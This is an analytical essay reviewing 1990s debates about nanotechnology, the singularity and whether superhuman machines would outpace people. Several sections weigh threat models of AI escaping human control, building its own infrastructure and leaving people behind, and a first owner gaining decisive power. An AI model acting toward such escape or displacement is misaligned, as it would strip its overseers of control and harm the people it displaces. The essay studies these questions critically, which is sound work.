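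Burkhead also asked whether a genie machine could be physically small. In 1996 he imagined the whole population of Japan fitting into a volume the size of a beach ball, with all its tools, factories and infrastructure, and importing whatever materials and energy it needed. He didn't believe anyone could miniaturize people, but he assumed it for the sake of argument. The tiny Japanese could still make practically anything on their own scale, but to be a genie machine for full-sized people, they would have to make full-sized ships, airports and cities. Burkhead compared this to asking the real Japan to make something the size of the Earth, and he wondered what would induce them to attempt it. He concluded that a beach-ball Japan would find a niche, perhaps repairing human cells, and would extend the existing economy without replacing it.

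If anything, he understated the difference in scale. A 300-metre ship is about 600 times as long as a beach ball is wide, and an object 600 times as long as Japan would be wider than the Sun. But small builders can make large things if they multiply as they build, which is how a single cell grows into a blue whale. Drexler relied most on this feature, since his assemblers were supposed to copy themselves, and Burkhead's thought experiment leaves it out by keeping the beach ball's population fixed. The thought experiment works better as a question about motives, because a hundred million people of any size would have plans of their own.

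### Machines that someone must program or pay

Burkhead developed the question about motives in a passage from *Geniebusters* that he posted to the list in April 1999. He imagines running a pipeline from his back yard to the Saudi oil fields. He summons Exxon's chief executive, hands over a specification and orders the company to finish within five years. The executives meet, retrain their staff, hire subcontractors and complete the pipeline on time. Burkhead asks whether the reader sees anything implausible. Exxon could probably do the work, but it has no reason to obey him.

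He then repeated the story with a mite-sized Exxon, whose employees, or robots of human intelligence, had all the abilities of the original. Making them smaller gives them no more reason to obey. (Burkhead had posted a version of this analogy in 1996, and Clark (1996), in *SCI and ECON nanotech*, replied that it would fit nanotechnology only after two adjustments.)

Burkhead thought a genie machine would need a designer he called a "Genie", an entity with at least human intelligence that works for free, and he thought no such entity could exist. If people have to program the robots, the robots' work includes human labour and is not free. If the robots need no programming, they have become agents, and their owner has to pay them or "find some other way to motivate them". A group of robots that could build a skyscraper unaided would in effect be a building contractor. He insisted that this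 was a point of logic and did not depend on what anyone could do with atoms or computers.

In his answer to Brown, he narrowed the claim to software that replaced people who make unsupervised decisions requiring human judgment. Many employees, he wrote, already work effectively as automatons, and machines do replace them. Automation would grow, he argued, but always within a larger realm that was not automated.

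Calling this logic claims too much, because the definition of an intelligent agent does not include wanting a salary, and whoever could design such a mind might also be able to design what it wants. Burkhead's own phrase about "some other way" of motivating the robots allows for that, and Brown thought the claim that robots would demand pay was unsupported. If Burkhead was right and the robots did have to be treated as paid contractors, the co-growth argument would face another difficulty. The robots would be new participants in the economy, with their own earnings and purposes, and the argument does not rule out their becoming richer and more capable than the people who hired them.

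He also argued that genie machines would not put an end to trade. Clemmensen had predicted that individuals with such machines could make everything needed for a lavish life and avoid the costs of trading. In *SCI and ECON Nanotech*, Burkhead (1996) asked why there is trade now. He compared a world of self-sufficient machine owners to early feudal Europe, where each baron's estate made its own food, clothes and horseshoes, none of them necessarily very good. He thought it was a theorem of economics that this arrangement is unstable if the machines are finite in four ways:

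- they use energy;
- they take time, and more time for some tasks than for others;
- they cost something to retool;
- they take some skill and effort to operate, which also varies with the task.

Owners would then become good at different things, specialize and trade. Burkhead called this the "Gradient Theorem" and considered the assumption about skill and effort crucial, since without it everyone would be equally expert at everything and have no need to trade.

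A small example shows that he was partly wrong about this. Suppose two neighbours own identical machines that take no skill to use, and each neighbour needs a chair and a coat. Each item takes an hour to make, and switching a machine from one product to the other takes two hours. A neighbour who makes both items alone spends four hours. If one neighbour makes two chairs and the other makes two coats, each spends only two hours before they swap. Retooling time alone is therefore enough to make trade worthwhile, as long as arranging the swap takes each of them less than two hours. Burkhead's assumptions leave out the cost of trading, which Clemmensen expected the machines to save.

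Burkhead illustrated the assumption about skill with his own computer. It was already a genie machine for software, because it could produce any program he asked for, but asking meant writing, testing and debugging the program. He preferred to buy a word processor from specialists. The next day, Burkhead (1996) wrote that designing and programming machinery for complex tasks "will always be a job for experts". This is already less true of small programs, which AI systems now write from a plain description. If expert design ever became as easy to request as Drexler imagined, Burkhead's economy would lose the scarcity of skill he relied on most, though not necessarily its markets.

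### Calibration

Burkhead called his method "calibration". He quoted Sandberg, who took the word to mean asking whether ideas are "really checked against reality". To calibrate a proposed technology, Burkhead looked for a more familiar task that would require the same work and judged the proposal by how hard that task would be.

In an earlier message of the *SCI and ECON Nanotech* thread, Burkhead (1996) compared home nanotechnology with organisms that already make things, such as a termite colony or an orange tree. None of them can make everything in one place, so he imagined closer comparisons: termites that could be reprogrammed to build any structure to a specification, and an orchard that could be reprogrammed to grow every kind of fruit in a small space. He then asked how much an entomologist would have to know about the genome and society of termites to reprogram them, and how long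 it would take. He argued that nanotechnology would take at least as long, because it involved the same work and its engineers would first have to invent the molecular machinery that biologists find ready-made in cells.

The last step was to imagine writing a computer simulation of the whole system, from the movement of single atoms up to a tree that reprograms itself to produce oak instead of cedar. Anyone who thought through the code this required would have "a very good calibration of the Nanotech project itself". The exercise removes the glamour of manipulating atoms and leaves the design problem. In Burkhead's view, the difficulty of that problem depends on the complexity of the task, not on the size of the parts.

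He applies the same method to free goods and trade, asking what causes the present arrangement and whether the new technology would remove that cause. In November 1999, a sympathetic reader, M. E. Smith, gave a historical example. Early promoters of nuclear power promised energy too cheap to meter because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. They were right about the physics, but the plants needed so many trained staff and safeguards that, according to Smith, their electricity cost more than electricity from coal.

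Calibration is a useful check on enthusiasm, but Burkhead's use of it has serious gaps. Nobody had made reprogrammable termites either, so he was using one unknown to estimate another, and he did not arrive at a date or a cost. Gubrud also complained that Burkhead appealed to common sense instead of engaging with *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book. Sunley (1998) dismissed calibration as a way of making poor analogies look better.

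The method also assumes that design work proceeds at human speed. If reprogramming termites would take human biologists fifty years, a much larger or faster workforce might need only five. Advocates of the singularity expected machines to provide that workforce, so a comparison with human projects cannot prove them wrong.

### What Burkhead did expect

Yudkowsky told Burkhead to say how he thought nanotechnology would happen, and Burkhead replied by quoting his site. He held that the ability to control individual atoms would certainly exist and that progress towards it was already well under way. He expected it to develop "step by step, over a period of decades", at the same rate as technology in general, and to leave the basic structure of the economy and the world unchanged.

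Within that structure he forecast exotic new materials, probably a cheaper and cleaner source of energy, and human cells and tissues that came ever closer to perfection. He also expected cell repair machines, but as highly modified cells that extended the immune system. They would not require self-copying diamond machinery or AI programs that write better AI programs. He was right about the general direction. Doctors now treat some blood cancers by removing a patient's immune cells, engineering them to attack the cancer and putting them back, while nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

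In his 1996 post, Burkhead expected new forms of life to proliferate as they had in the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared. He sometimes thought of what was coming as "the crystallization". He counted corporations among the new forms, since they had not existed three hundred years earlier. This fits poorly with his 1999 statement that new technologies, however revolutionary they seem, occur "within a certain unchanging framework". If the corporation was a new kind of living thing, the framework has changed within recent history, and Burkhead needed a reason to think it would not change again.

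### Whether people can understand what they are making

Even if the economy absorbs new machines, people might lose track of what the machines are doing. Vinge thought they would, and compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson answered in 1998 that minds do not form a single ranking in which each level is incomprehensible to the one below. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract understanding. Humans gained that ability when they acquired general language, which can express a huge range of claims about things that nobody present has experienced. How well one mind understands another would then depend mainly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds in general.

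Hanson accepted that the best account of future minds might use concepts nobody had yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop them or have them explained. He gave the example of quantum computers, which researchers had learned a great deal about after only a few years of serious work. He also observed that groups already understand and manage things that are too complex for any one person.

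Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He had also come to find it more plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but would have extraordinarily good intuition to draw on. Hal Finney defended an even more modest position in a list post (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He thought people might be able to predict superhuman minds about as well as butterflies predict people. Butterflies know nothing of human society, but they avoid large animals, including people, and this is a successful prediction at the level of detail that matters to them. Such limited predictions would not help people keep up, however, so the co-growth argument depends on Hanson's stronger claim.

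Sullivan's version drew on the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine is an idealized computer that can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Sullivan thought that many people can act as such machines. A superior mind might find all present human knowledge obvious and quickly explore several layers beyond it, but he thought a broad-minded person with enough time could still learn what it found. In a July 1998 list message, he condensed the point to "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer". He compared the difference between the two minds to that between a Pentium and an older processor. He considered a difference in kind, such as that between a computer and a wristwatch, possible, but he had seen no evidence for one.

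This is correct about what is computable, but it leaves out how long the computation takes. A person who worked through one step a second would need about 32,000 years to follow what a machine running a trillion steps a second does in one second. Sullivan acknowledged this when he allowed for a "practical singularity", in which beings that think a thousand times faster than people arise and swamp them, though he didn't think it inevitable or especially likely.

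Sullivan's better argument was that progress looks bewildering mainly to people who imagine watching it while they themselves stay the same. Isolated hunter-gatherers who meet an industrial society are in that position, but people at the cutting edge cause the changes, follow their colleagues' work and keep revising their ideas. Sullivan found it implausible that even they would be unable to follow the singularity as it happened, and he thought the rest of humanity could keep up too, though perhaps only with much better schools.

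In a post of 13 September, also among those selected by Finney and colleagues, Sullivan argued that superhuman intelligence had arrived long ago. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, but companies make both. Language, money, writing and law let people form organizations for projects that no individual could grasp, and dissolve them afterwards. The chief executive is only human but makes decisions that depend on a superhuman amount of earlier work by others. If this was what a singularity meant, Sullivan wrote, it had already happened or was still going on. But the organizations in his examples are all made up of people, so they could not outgrow people.

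Five days later he applied the idea to chip design, where he doubted that engineers could build current chips without the previous ones. In his crude model, an unaided designer has to think up possibilities, evaluate them and remember them. Paper takes over much of the remembering and computers take over much of the evaluation, so the designer is free to "just come up with ideas". Sullivan called the next step obvious, presumably meaning that computers would come up with the ideas too, and he saw no reason why it should make progress explosive instead of exponential. But each earlier tool took over only part of the work and made the designer more productive at the rest. Once computers also supply the ideas, chips could go on improving whether or not any engineer kept up.

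## Replies from those who expected machines to outrun their makers

### Old bodies and new tools

In September 1996 Burkhead asked what separates improving people from improving their tools. Clark replied within a day that the tools have changed and the people have not. When a stone axe was one of the best tools available, anyone who found a freshly killed large animal was right to eat as much as possible, because the next one might be a long time coming. People now have refrigerators and grocery shops, but they keep the old appetite and get fat. Clark added that he would have loved to solve differential equations in his head, but people are terrible at it because the ability did nothing for their ancestors' survival, while even primitive computers are very good at it.

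A person with a computer solves the equations easily, and Burkhead could have said that the pair is what matters, but the computer supplied all of the pair's improvement. In an earlier message that Burkhead quoted, Clark wrote that "in the singularity we become our tools", and his examples show why he thought this would be new. Until then, the tools keep improving while people stay roughly as evolution left them. He overstated this a little, since schooling and writing have made people far better at mathematics than their Stone Age ancestors, whose brains were much the same.

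Clark conceded much of Burkhead's economics. He wrote that the prices of familiar goods would approach zero without ever reaching it, and that tiny machines would still have to be designed and programmed. Burkhead had spent much of his effort arguing that the economy would survive the singularity, and Clark was certain that an economy would exist afterward, because any system that obeys the laws of thermodynamics must have something like one. But Clark had no idea what it would be like, and Burkhead's talk of a mere "adjustment" reminded him of NASA calling the explosion of a space shuttle an "energetic disassembly".

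Burkhead expected factories to go on employing biotechnologists with rare and expensive skills. Clark answered that a skilled person differs from an unskilled one only in the pattern of atoms in the brain, and that nanotechnology is about changing such patterns. If skill is physical, Clark was right in principle, but his answer required a machine that could read one living brain and rewrite another, and someone who knew which differences between the two made one person a biotechnologist. That is a much harder problem than building a factory. The argument is far stronger for machines, because everything a computer program has learned is stored as numbers, which anyone with access can copy without understanding them.

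Clark also denied that molecular manufacturing would produce both masterpieces and cheap generic goods. He thought a shoddy design would never get past the prototype, since a better one would cost no more to build and reverse engineering would be trivial. Software gives some reason to doubt this, since bad programs are common even though a good program costs no more to copy. They persist because good programmers are scarce, users want different things and companies protect their code.

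### An Earth in six years

Burkhead had compared asking his beach-ball Japan for a ship to asking the real Japan for something the size of the Earth. Clark told him to "do the math". He assumed that the beach ball had a volume of one cubic foot and took a full month to make a second one, which he considered a very long time for nanotechnology. Under these assumptions, he wrote, making something as big as the Earth would take only six years.

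The two balls make two more in the second month, so after n months there are 2ⁿ of them. The Earth's volume is about 3.8 × 10²² cubic feet, or about 2⁷⁵, so the balls reach that volume in 75 months, or six and a quarter years. At exactly six years, three doublings earlier, they would have only an eighth of it.

A ship takes much less time. A cubic foot of diamond weighs about 100 kilograms, so if the balls were as dense as diamond, they would weigh about 100,000 tonnes after twenty months, as much as a large aircraft carrier. If the original ball worked alone, adding one cubic foot a month, reaching that weight would take more than 80,000 years.

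This answers Burkhead's point about size. Clark assumed the machines had enough matter and energy, as Burkhead had allowed for the sake of argument. In the real world, energy would run short well before the machines reached the size of a planet. Suppose assembling a kilogram of machinery takes as much energy as burning a kilogram of coal releases. In the forty-eighth month the machines would then need nearly all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and from then on the energy supply would limit how fast they grew. But they could have finished the ship more than two years before that.

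The calculation does not help with design. Clark wrote that making anything takes the ability to put the parts in place without damaging them and the information about where they go. Doubling multiplies the machines that place the parts, but it doesn't shorten the time someone needs to design a ship or the first beach ball.

Clark answered Burkhead's hundred million jobs with a machine that has thousands of trillions of parts per ounce. But having many parts doesn't give a machine many skills, since a plain diamond has an enormous number of atoms and hardly any design. Clark also didn't say what would induce a hundred million tiny people to build a ship, and instead replaced them with machines that move atoms and have no desires.

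### Copying a finished design

A better answer about design appeared on the list three years later. In November 1999 a subscriber started a thread called *No Singularity?* by asking whether anyone had written a critique of *Geniebusters*. Burkhead had compared getting a swarm of tiny machines to change from one thing into another with writing Windows 2000 from scratch. Dan Fabulich granted that programming assemblers might be extremely hard, but replied that once someone had done that work, repeating the change would be like installing Windows 2000. After programmers had worked out how to make one battleship, he argued, they could order more without much effort.

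If a design costs D and each copy costs c in materials and energy, then n copies cost D/n + c apiece. With a $100 million design and $10 of materials and energy per copy, a single copy costs just over $100 million, a million copies cost $110 each, and a hundred million cost $11 each. Robert Bradbury, another subscriber, used the same reasoning to argue that nanotechnology could make even ordinary goods cheap. He imagined bricks that read a building's plan and stack themselves, with their design cost spread over millions of buildings. He also used M. E. Smith's example of nuclear power to support his own side. In his view, the American industry had suffered from complex designs by many vendors, while the French "got it right" by mass-producing a single standard one.

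Burkhead had already conceded much of this in April 1999. He told Brown that a completely automated system, "like a programmable machine tool", could make any item from a fixed list of products of moderate size. He reserved his argument for a machine that could make literally anything. This distinction is sensible because copying makes existing designs cheap but does not create new ones. Burkhead's economy would therefore keep its designers but could lose most of its factory workers.

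Sunley had extended the copying argument to the designers. His message is dated April 1998, and one archive of the list files it under that date, but another files it under the second quarter of 1999. The later date must be right, because Sunley criticises numbered sections of a website that Burkhead did not start building until the summer of 1998.

Sunley took up the idea of "microserfs", software agents that do complex work, such as programming, inside a computer's memory. Once someone had created one, he argued, anybody could copy it as easily as any other program and run as many as they liked. He observed that a program's description is the program itself, whereas a ship still has to be built from its blueprint.

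If such agents existed, the cost of a new design would fall towards the cost of running them, and the strongest scarcity left in Burkhead's argument would disappear. His standard reply was that agents with human judgment would want to be paid. But with unlimited copies competing for the same work, their pay would tend to fall to the cost of running one more, and human designers would have to compete at that price.

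Sunley also objected that Burkhead treated complexity as a measure of cost. Sunley had paid about $900 for a computer with a 450-megahertz Pentium II processor, while his father had paid about $2,000 in the late 1980s for one with a much simpler 20-megahertz chip. The comparison counts against any simple rule that complicated things are expensive. It also illustrates Burkhead's view quite well, since the newer chip came from larger and costlier factories, in an industry that had grown gradually and sold to millions of customers.

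### Machines that can inspect themselves

Burkhead also argued against runaway AI by disputing what he called the Bootstrapping Theorem, the belief that robots equal to humans could improve themselves beyond the human level even though humans cannot. Fabulich defended this belief. He thought people are held back mainly because they cannot examine the exact state of their own brains and find it even harder to make precise changes, whereas an AI could do both.

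It is an advantage, though a smaller one than Fabulich supposed. Researchers can now read and alter every number in a neural network but still cannot explain much of what the network does. They can, however, test a change on a copy and discard the change if it fails, which nobody can do with a brain.

Burkhead also said that there was no Moore's law for software, so AI programs would not improve exponentially. Fabulich answered that the ordinary Moore's law was enough. He claimed that programs from 1990 ran hundreds or even thousands of times as fast on the computers of 1999, and that an AI that thought like a person but a hundred times faster would be a huge step forward. But doubling every eighteen months gives only a 64-fold gain over nine years, so he overstated the speedup. An AI that relied only on faster chips to improve would also have to wait for each new generation of them.

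A year earlier Vinge had suggested how to tell whether software would hold back progress. He would bet on stagnation if powerful systems remained the product of deterministic engineering, but he thought the singularity was likely if programmers turned to unpredictable, "biological" methods. Developers now train their most capable systems on data instead of writing out the rules, which is close to the methods he described.

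Fabulich's shortest answer was to Burkhead's claim that automated systems always exist in a larger context that is not automated. He agreed that this is true of all present systems, but argued that nobody was claiming human-level AI already existed, so existing machines could not show that it never would.

### Whether Burkhead was attacking a straw man

Several people on the list thought Burkhead had refuted something they didn't believe. Yudkowsky complained in April 1999 that Burkhead was "stomping on the greasy smear where there used to lie a dead horse". He told Burkhead to address Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* and Yudkowsky's own *Coding a Transhuman AI* instead of the popular *Engines of Creation*.

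Burkhead responded by quoting the introduction Drexler had written only a couple of years earlier for the web edition of *Engines*. In it, Drexler said there was "not much I'd change" in the book and that its basic concepts had survived critical examination. Burkhead was also annoyed that Yudkowsky had, by his own admission, "swooped through" only two chapters of the site. Burkhead could not make the same complaint about a subscriber in Houston, who had read the site and called it worthwhile but thought it often attacked a straw man.

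The dispute resumed in November. Brown said the site mostly opposed a "nano-Santa Claus viewpoint" that few on the list held. He and others expected something more like the computer revolution, with fast exponential improvement but no instant paradise. Finney thought this was a little unfair to Burkhead, because many people on the list and in nanotechnology circles did expect a much faster transformation. He cited Yudkowsky's recent posts as an example. Hanson agreed with Brown that few smart people who took nanotechnology seriously held the Santa Claus view. But he considered it fair to criticize, because he thought most readers of *Engines* would naturally come away with it and Drexler had not disavowed it clearly enough in print.

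David Blenkinsop defended Drexler against Burkhead by pointing out that Drexler had put "genie machine" in quotation marks, as an analogy, and had ended the paragraph with a warning about danger. Blenkinsop compared Burkhead to a pupil who sees a triangle cut from construction paper and writes an essay called "Construction Paper Busters" to prove that triangles are not made of paper. Blenkinsop was right that "genie machine" was an analogy, but the passage, as Burkhead quoted it, continues "What you ask for, it will produce", which is a literal prediction.

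Brown replied to Finney that in Yudkowsky's scenario, superhuman intelligence causes the rapid change, and nanotechnology is only a convenient tool for it. Finney answered that Burkhead's main target was genies of any kind, including AI ones, and that many serious thinkers expected AI and nanotechnology to arrive close together and to bring overnight change once both existed.

Burkhead's critique of *Engines* was therefore legitimate, and he had largely won the argument about a sudden assembler breakthrough, since he reported that not even his most hostile critics would defend the idea. But this does not refute people who expect the speed to come from AI. To answer them, he relied on his claim that a machine able to design things would have to be either programmed or paid.

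### A law without numbers

Gubrud instead complained that Burkhead declared various costs and limitations fatal to Drexler's project but "never calculates a number". Bradbury similarly wanted to hear from people who knew the technologies well. Burkhead replied to Bradbury that, "for the thousandth time", he was not discussing what can or cannot be done. He compared his claim to Newton's third law, which doesn't limit how hard anyone can push but means there will always be an equal and opposite force.

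Newton's law specifies that the opposite force is equal, which physicists can check. Burkhead's law, by comparison, states that some part of the world will always remain outside automation, but not how much. It holds in an economy where people do nine-tenths of the work, and also in one where a single person approves the plans each morning. Anyone who wants to know whether machines will leave people behind needs to distinguish between those two economies, and that requires numbers.

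Clark objected that Burkhead's own forecasts amounted to a singularity. He recalled that earlier in 1999 Burkhead had argued against a singularity and then told readers to hang on for another twenty or thirty years, because those who affiliated with the right group would not have to die at all. Burkhead had also forecast what would probably be the greatest extinction event in 200 million years.

Burkhead answered by repeating what he had told Clark in April. He granted that this was partly semantics and that such events might count as a discontinuity on a geological time scale, but he said that up close there would be no discontinuity "from a delta-epsilon standpoint". In calculus, a curve is continuous if small enough steps along it always produce small changes in height. This definition rules out jumps but doesn't limit steepness. Exponential growth with a doubling time of one day is therefore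 continuous, but its continuity would not reassure the people living through it.

Burkhead explained the extinction by predicting that engineers would design "hard life". These cells would have a richer model of themselves and their surroundings than natural cells do, control their own evolution, use materials such as Teflon and carbon nanotubes, and draw on more powerful sources of energy. Over time they would push natural cells into a minor position in the ecosystem, like that of anaerobic bacteria today. The few humans who built hard technology into their own cells would no longer degenerate with age. Burkhead said all this would take place within an "unchanging framework", in which organisms eat each other and species come and go. But people could be among the species that go, and his forecast has a product of human engineering largely displacing the kind of life that made it.

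### Vinge on what people could understand

Part of the co-growth argument is that people can go on understanding what they make, and Vinge partly conceded this. In 1998 he still had an intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, which he admitted rested partly on analogies with distributed computer systems. But over the previous five or ten years, what he called a "more level-headed view", similar to Hanson's, had seemed more and more plausible to him.

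Vinge borrowed Minsky's description of a mind as a society of many simpler agents to imagine a superhuman whose self-aware part was no deeper than a person. That part would make the top-level decisions for a society of agents far more complicated than a person's, and the whole would be more creative and competent than any human. Sullivan had described companies in much the same way, with an ordinary human chief executive at the top. If Vinge's picture is right, a person might be able to fill the top position in a superhuman system, at least if the system could wait for decisions made at human speed.

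Hanson was mostly satisfied. He concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked the word for some reason, and he found it hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". But on 16 September, in one of the posts in Finney and colleagues, Hanson gave up on the focused discussion he had tried to organize. He wrote that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do, and that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his more dramatic opinions about timing.

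Vinge's retreat helps the co-growth argument less than it might seem, because people might understand what machines were doing long after they had stopped contributing, just as someone can follow a football match without being good enough to play in it. Vinge made a more damaging remark in his reply to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford. He thought it plausible that superhuman minds would quickly build their own infrastructure and have little need of the people left behind. If so, Burkhead's ecology of factories could carry on without the people who built it.

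### Who "we" are

Burkhead asked whether tools are just extensions of "ourselves" but did not define the word. The answer depends on whom it includes, a question that comes up repeatedly in these replies.

In November 1996 a subscriber named David Musick worried that intelligent machines would become more powerful than people and escape their control. Burkhead said that corporations are machines too, and not always under human control. He added that Sun Microsystems, a computer company, was "way more intelligent and powerful than I am", but that he did not consider it a threat to his existence. By his own account, people had already made something that surpassed them individually. Musick answered that Burkhead had not considered some things.

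Burkhead left out that Sun employed thousands of people, so when the company became more capable, many people did too. If Sun had gradually replaced its engineers, managers and sales staff with software, it could have kept growing more intelligent and powerful without making anyone more capable.

If "we" means people together with their machines, then tools can never outgrow us, because any improvement in them is an improvement in what "we" can do. Suppose people contribute 10 units of ability and machines contribute 1. If the machines improve until they contribute 990 and the people stay at 10, "our" ability rises from 11 to 1,000, while the human share of it falls from 91 per cent to 1 per cent. The co-growth argument is true in this sense, but it would still be true if people contributed nothing.

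Most of Burkhead's readers presumably cared about the human beings. If "we" means only them, the argument predicts that tools will not get much better unless people do too. Sullivan's account of chip design, in which the engineer still supplies the ideas, supports this as long as people do some essential part of the work. The argument therefore also has to assume that machines cannot take over making machines. People could also keep up if they improved their own minds as quickly as the machines improved, which is roughly what Clark meant by becoming our tools. But none of the exercise equipment, vitamins or libraries in Burkhead's "tool-body" improves people nearly that fast.

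Burkhead did assert the premise, or something that sounds like it, when he insisted that a larger, unautomated realm would always surround the automated one. He based this on a distinction between automatons, which someone has to program, and agents, which make their own decisions. But he thought many employees were automatons for practical purposes, and he wrote that robots that could build a skyscraper without being programmed "have crossed over to our side", so that their work "amounts to the same thing as 'human labor.'" On this definition, a machine that learned to design other machines would count as one of us rather than as automation, and the larger realm would still be unautomated even if no human beings were left in it.

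## The argument that a superintelligence would have to work through society

Burkhead doubted that machines would ever take over the judgment of the people who build and run things. Other critics accepted that machines might become far more intelligent than people, but argued that such machines would still need laboratories, suppliers, customers and colleagues, all of which work at their own speed.

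### A surge instead of a singularity

Max More, co-founder of the Extropy Institute, was one of the thirteen commentators in Hanson's 1998 discussion. He found the idea of a singularity appealing and thought this was a reason to be careful, because the idea combined technological excitement with the hopes of a religious apocalypse. He questioned the assumptions that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly and almost automatically, and that it would then change everything within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

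More had no doubt that human-level AI would eventually arrive, but he expected it to be difficult to go further. Speeding up a human-level mind would be easy, but the faster mind would still have a limited imagination and struggle with long chains of reasoning. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not yet used it to reach a higher level. He thought faster thinking would make no major difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, and that enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

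This argument underrates speed. Researchers who thought a thousand times faster than people would get through ten years of human thinking in less than four days, and they might well find the better ideas that More considered necessary. He accepted that millions of fast minds working together would produce "impressively swift improvements". But he did not expect a radical break, partly because much of their work would consist of running experiments, waiting for the results and getting slower minds to cooperate.

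Time spent waiting limits how much faster thinking can speed up research. Suppose a project takes five years, with four spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments, deliveries and other people. A mind a thousand times as fast would finish the thinking in a day and a half, but the project would still take just over a year, making it only about five times as fast. A mind a million times as fast would hardly do better. The result depends on the share of time spent waiting, which More did not estimate.

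More had even stronger doubts that superintelligence would transform the world overnight. "Even if superintelligence appears discontinuously," he wrote, "the effects on the world will be continuous." A superintelligence would need plenty of money and the help of people, corporations and other machines to achieve anything. It would speed up the economy around it a little, but would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. More noted that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity seemed to improve.

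He also thought that a superintelligence would face strong competition from billions of people who had already enhanced their own minds, and from corporations that linked those minds with much better software. This part of the forecast looks wrong so far, since AI systems improved enormously between 1998 and 2026 while human brains stayed the same.

Max More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", though he acknowledged that he might be wrong. He rejected a nearly vertical curve, which is a demanding standard for a singularity. If superintelligence took decades to develop from human-level AI, his surge would be what people now call a soft takeoff, which Vinge counted as one form of the singularity. In his reply, Vinge still expected an extremely fast transition, but he said a slow one would be much safer and hoped for it.

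### Resistance

Benford made a similar objection in the language of physics. "Every singularity", he wrote, "can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant that nothing works perfectly, and that breakdowns and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that tried to race ahead. He expected most of humanity to take no part and barely notice. The few who disappeared from view would still have to protect themselves from envious neighbours, and to deal with everyone else if they wanted physical power.

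Whether resistance prevents a singularity depends on how fast the resistance grows. Hyperbolic growth follows X′ = aX². If resistance grows in proportion to X, the equation becomes X′ = aX² − bX. Once X is larger than b/a, it still reaches infinity in a finite time, because X² outgrows X. To remove the infinity, resistance has to grow faster than the aX² term. In X′ = aX² − cX³, for example, X levels off at a/c.

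Even then the ceiling can be very high. The hyperbola that starts at 100 and gains about 1 in the first year would, without a ceiling, become infinite in year 100. If the new term sets a ceiling of one million, the curve still reaches 10,000 in year 99, almost exactly on schedule, and comes within 1 per cent of the ceiling a little over a year later. Benford would be right that there was no singularity, but the quantity would have grown ten-thousandfold, nearly all of it in the last two years.

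Vinge replied that some seemingly immovable barriers might be misconceptions. He disagreed with Benford only in that he expected superhumans to have their own infrastructure soon, but he did not explain how they would acquire it. This omission matters because people can cut off a machine that depends on their power stations and suppliers.

Michael Nielsen, another commentator, questioned whether independent machines would want to take over at all. He observed that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that very intelligent machines might occupy some niche that people hardly use. Bacteria and humans could each reasonably be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition. If Nielsen was right, machines could outgrow people and still leave them alone. Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria, and suggested that superhumans might prefer the surface of a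 neutron star, where they could process data faster. But he worried that second- and third-rate superhumans might be stuck here with us.

### The smallest group that can keep inventing

Anders Sandberg based his argument on specialisation. As knowledge grows, people find it harder to keep up with more than a small part of it, while new products combine more and more fields. A project therefore needs many kinds of specialist. A small group will lack some of them, and if it hires them, it is no longer small. Sandberg guessed that a group able to go on developing technology indefinitely by itself would have to be somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy in size.

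If a small nation has five million people, the upper end of this range was more than a thousand times the lower end in 1998, so Sandberg asked a good question but was far from answering it. But even five million people are far more than any laboratory employs, so his argument is a strong reason to doubt that a few people with a brilliant invention could leave everyone else behind.

Sandberg also considered whether one technology could give its first owner practically unlimited power. Rivals would have to be unable to stop it by any means, including hiding and infiltration. The owner would need a long enough lead to prevent similar inventions, a way to detect them, and the will to act even if desperate opponents might retaliate. Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions, since the United States could not control their development worldwide. He also expected superintelligence to emerge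 from plenty of earlier research and competing groups. AI has developed this way so far, with rival companies releasing comparable systems within months of one another.

Sandberg's argument about group size works less well if the specialists are machines. Human experts take many years to train, and each new one has to start from the beginning. An economy that needs 10,000 kinds of expertise needs at least 10,000 people, plus many more to teach, feed and eventually replace them. If programs acquired the same skills, new experts could be copied instead of trained, as in Sunley's argument about designers. The group would still need all the knowledge, but not the population of a country.

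In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge suggested that one sign of this would be the most effective research organisations no longer having crippling shortages of scientists, engineers and businesspeople. Another would be persistent unemployment, as distinct from jobs moving to new industries.

Hanson drew a more hopeful conclusion from the division of labour. Groups already manage things too complex for any one person, so he saw no reason to expect the limits of individual minds to halt progress, even without superintelligence. He thought the members of some future society might be simpler than human beings, in which case a human could understand that society's systems better than its typical member could. On this view, a machine would have to surpass civilisation as a whole, not just its cleverest member, before it could outpace society.

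### Heylighen's Global Brain

More and Sandberg thought that society would slow a superintelligence down, but Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher, argued that one could not arise outside society at all. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), he held that intelligence depends on a rich, continuous exchange with the outside world through the senses and muscles, so it could not develop in a closed system. He thought superhuman intelligence was possible, but only as a "Global Brain", a self-organizing network of people, computers and other technologies. Sullivan similarly claimed that companies are already superhuman, but he did not rule out a standalone superhuman machine.

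Heylighen's target was a three-step argument, which Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restated when he replied to 26 commentaries on his original article.

1. There will be human-level AI within centuries.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Within further decades, there will be AI as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse.

Each step assumes no interruption, such as a catastrophe, a lack of resources or a loss of interest in building better systems. The timetable is slow enough to fit More's surge.

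Chalmers replied that if bodies and culture are essential to intelligence, engineers can supply them. They could put an AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain, which would take more computing power. Heylighen had also suggested that a machine without values would improve ever more slowly until it levelled off. Chalmers answered that the only reason Heylighen gave was that values need a rich environment, which an AI could have too.

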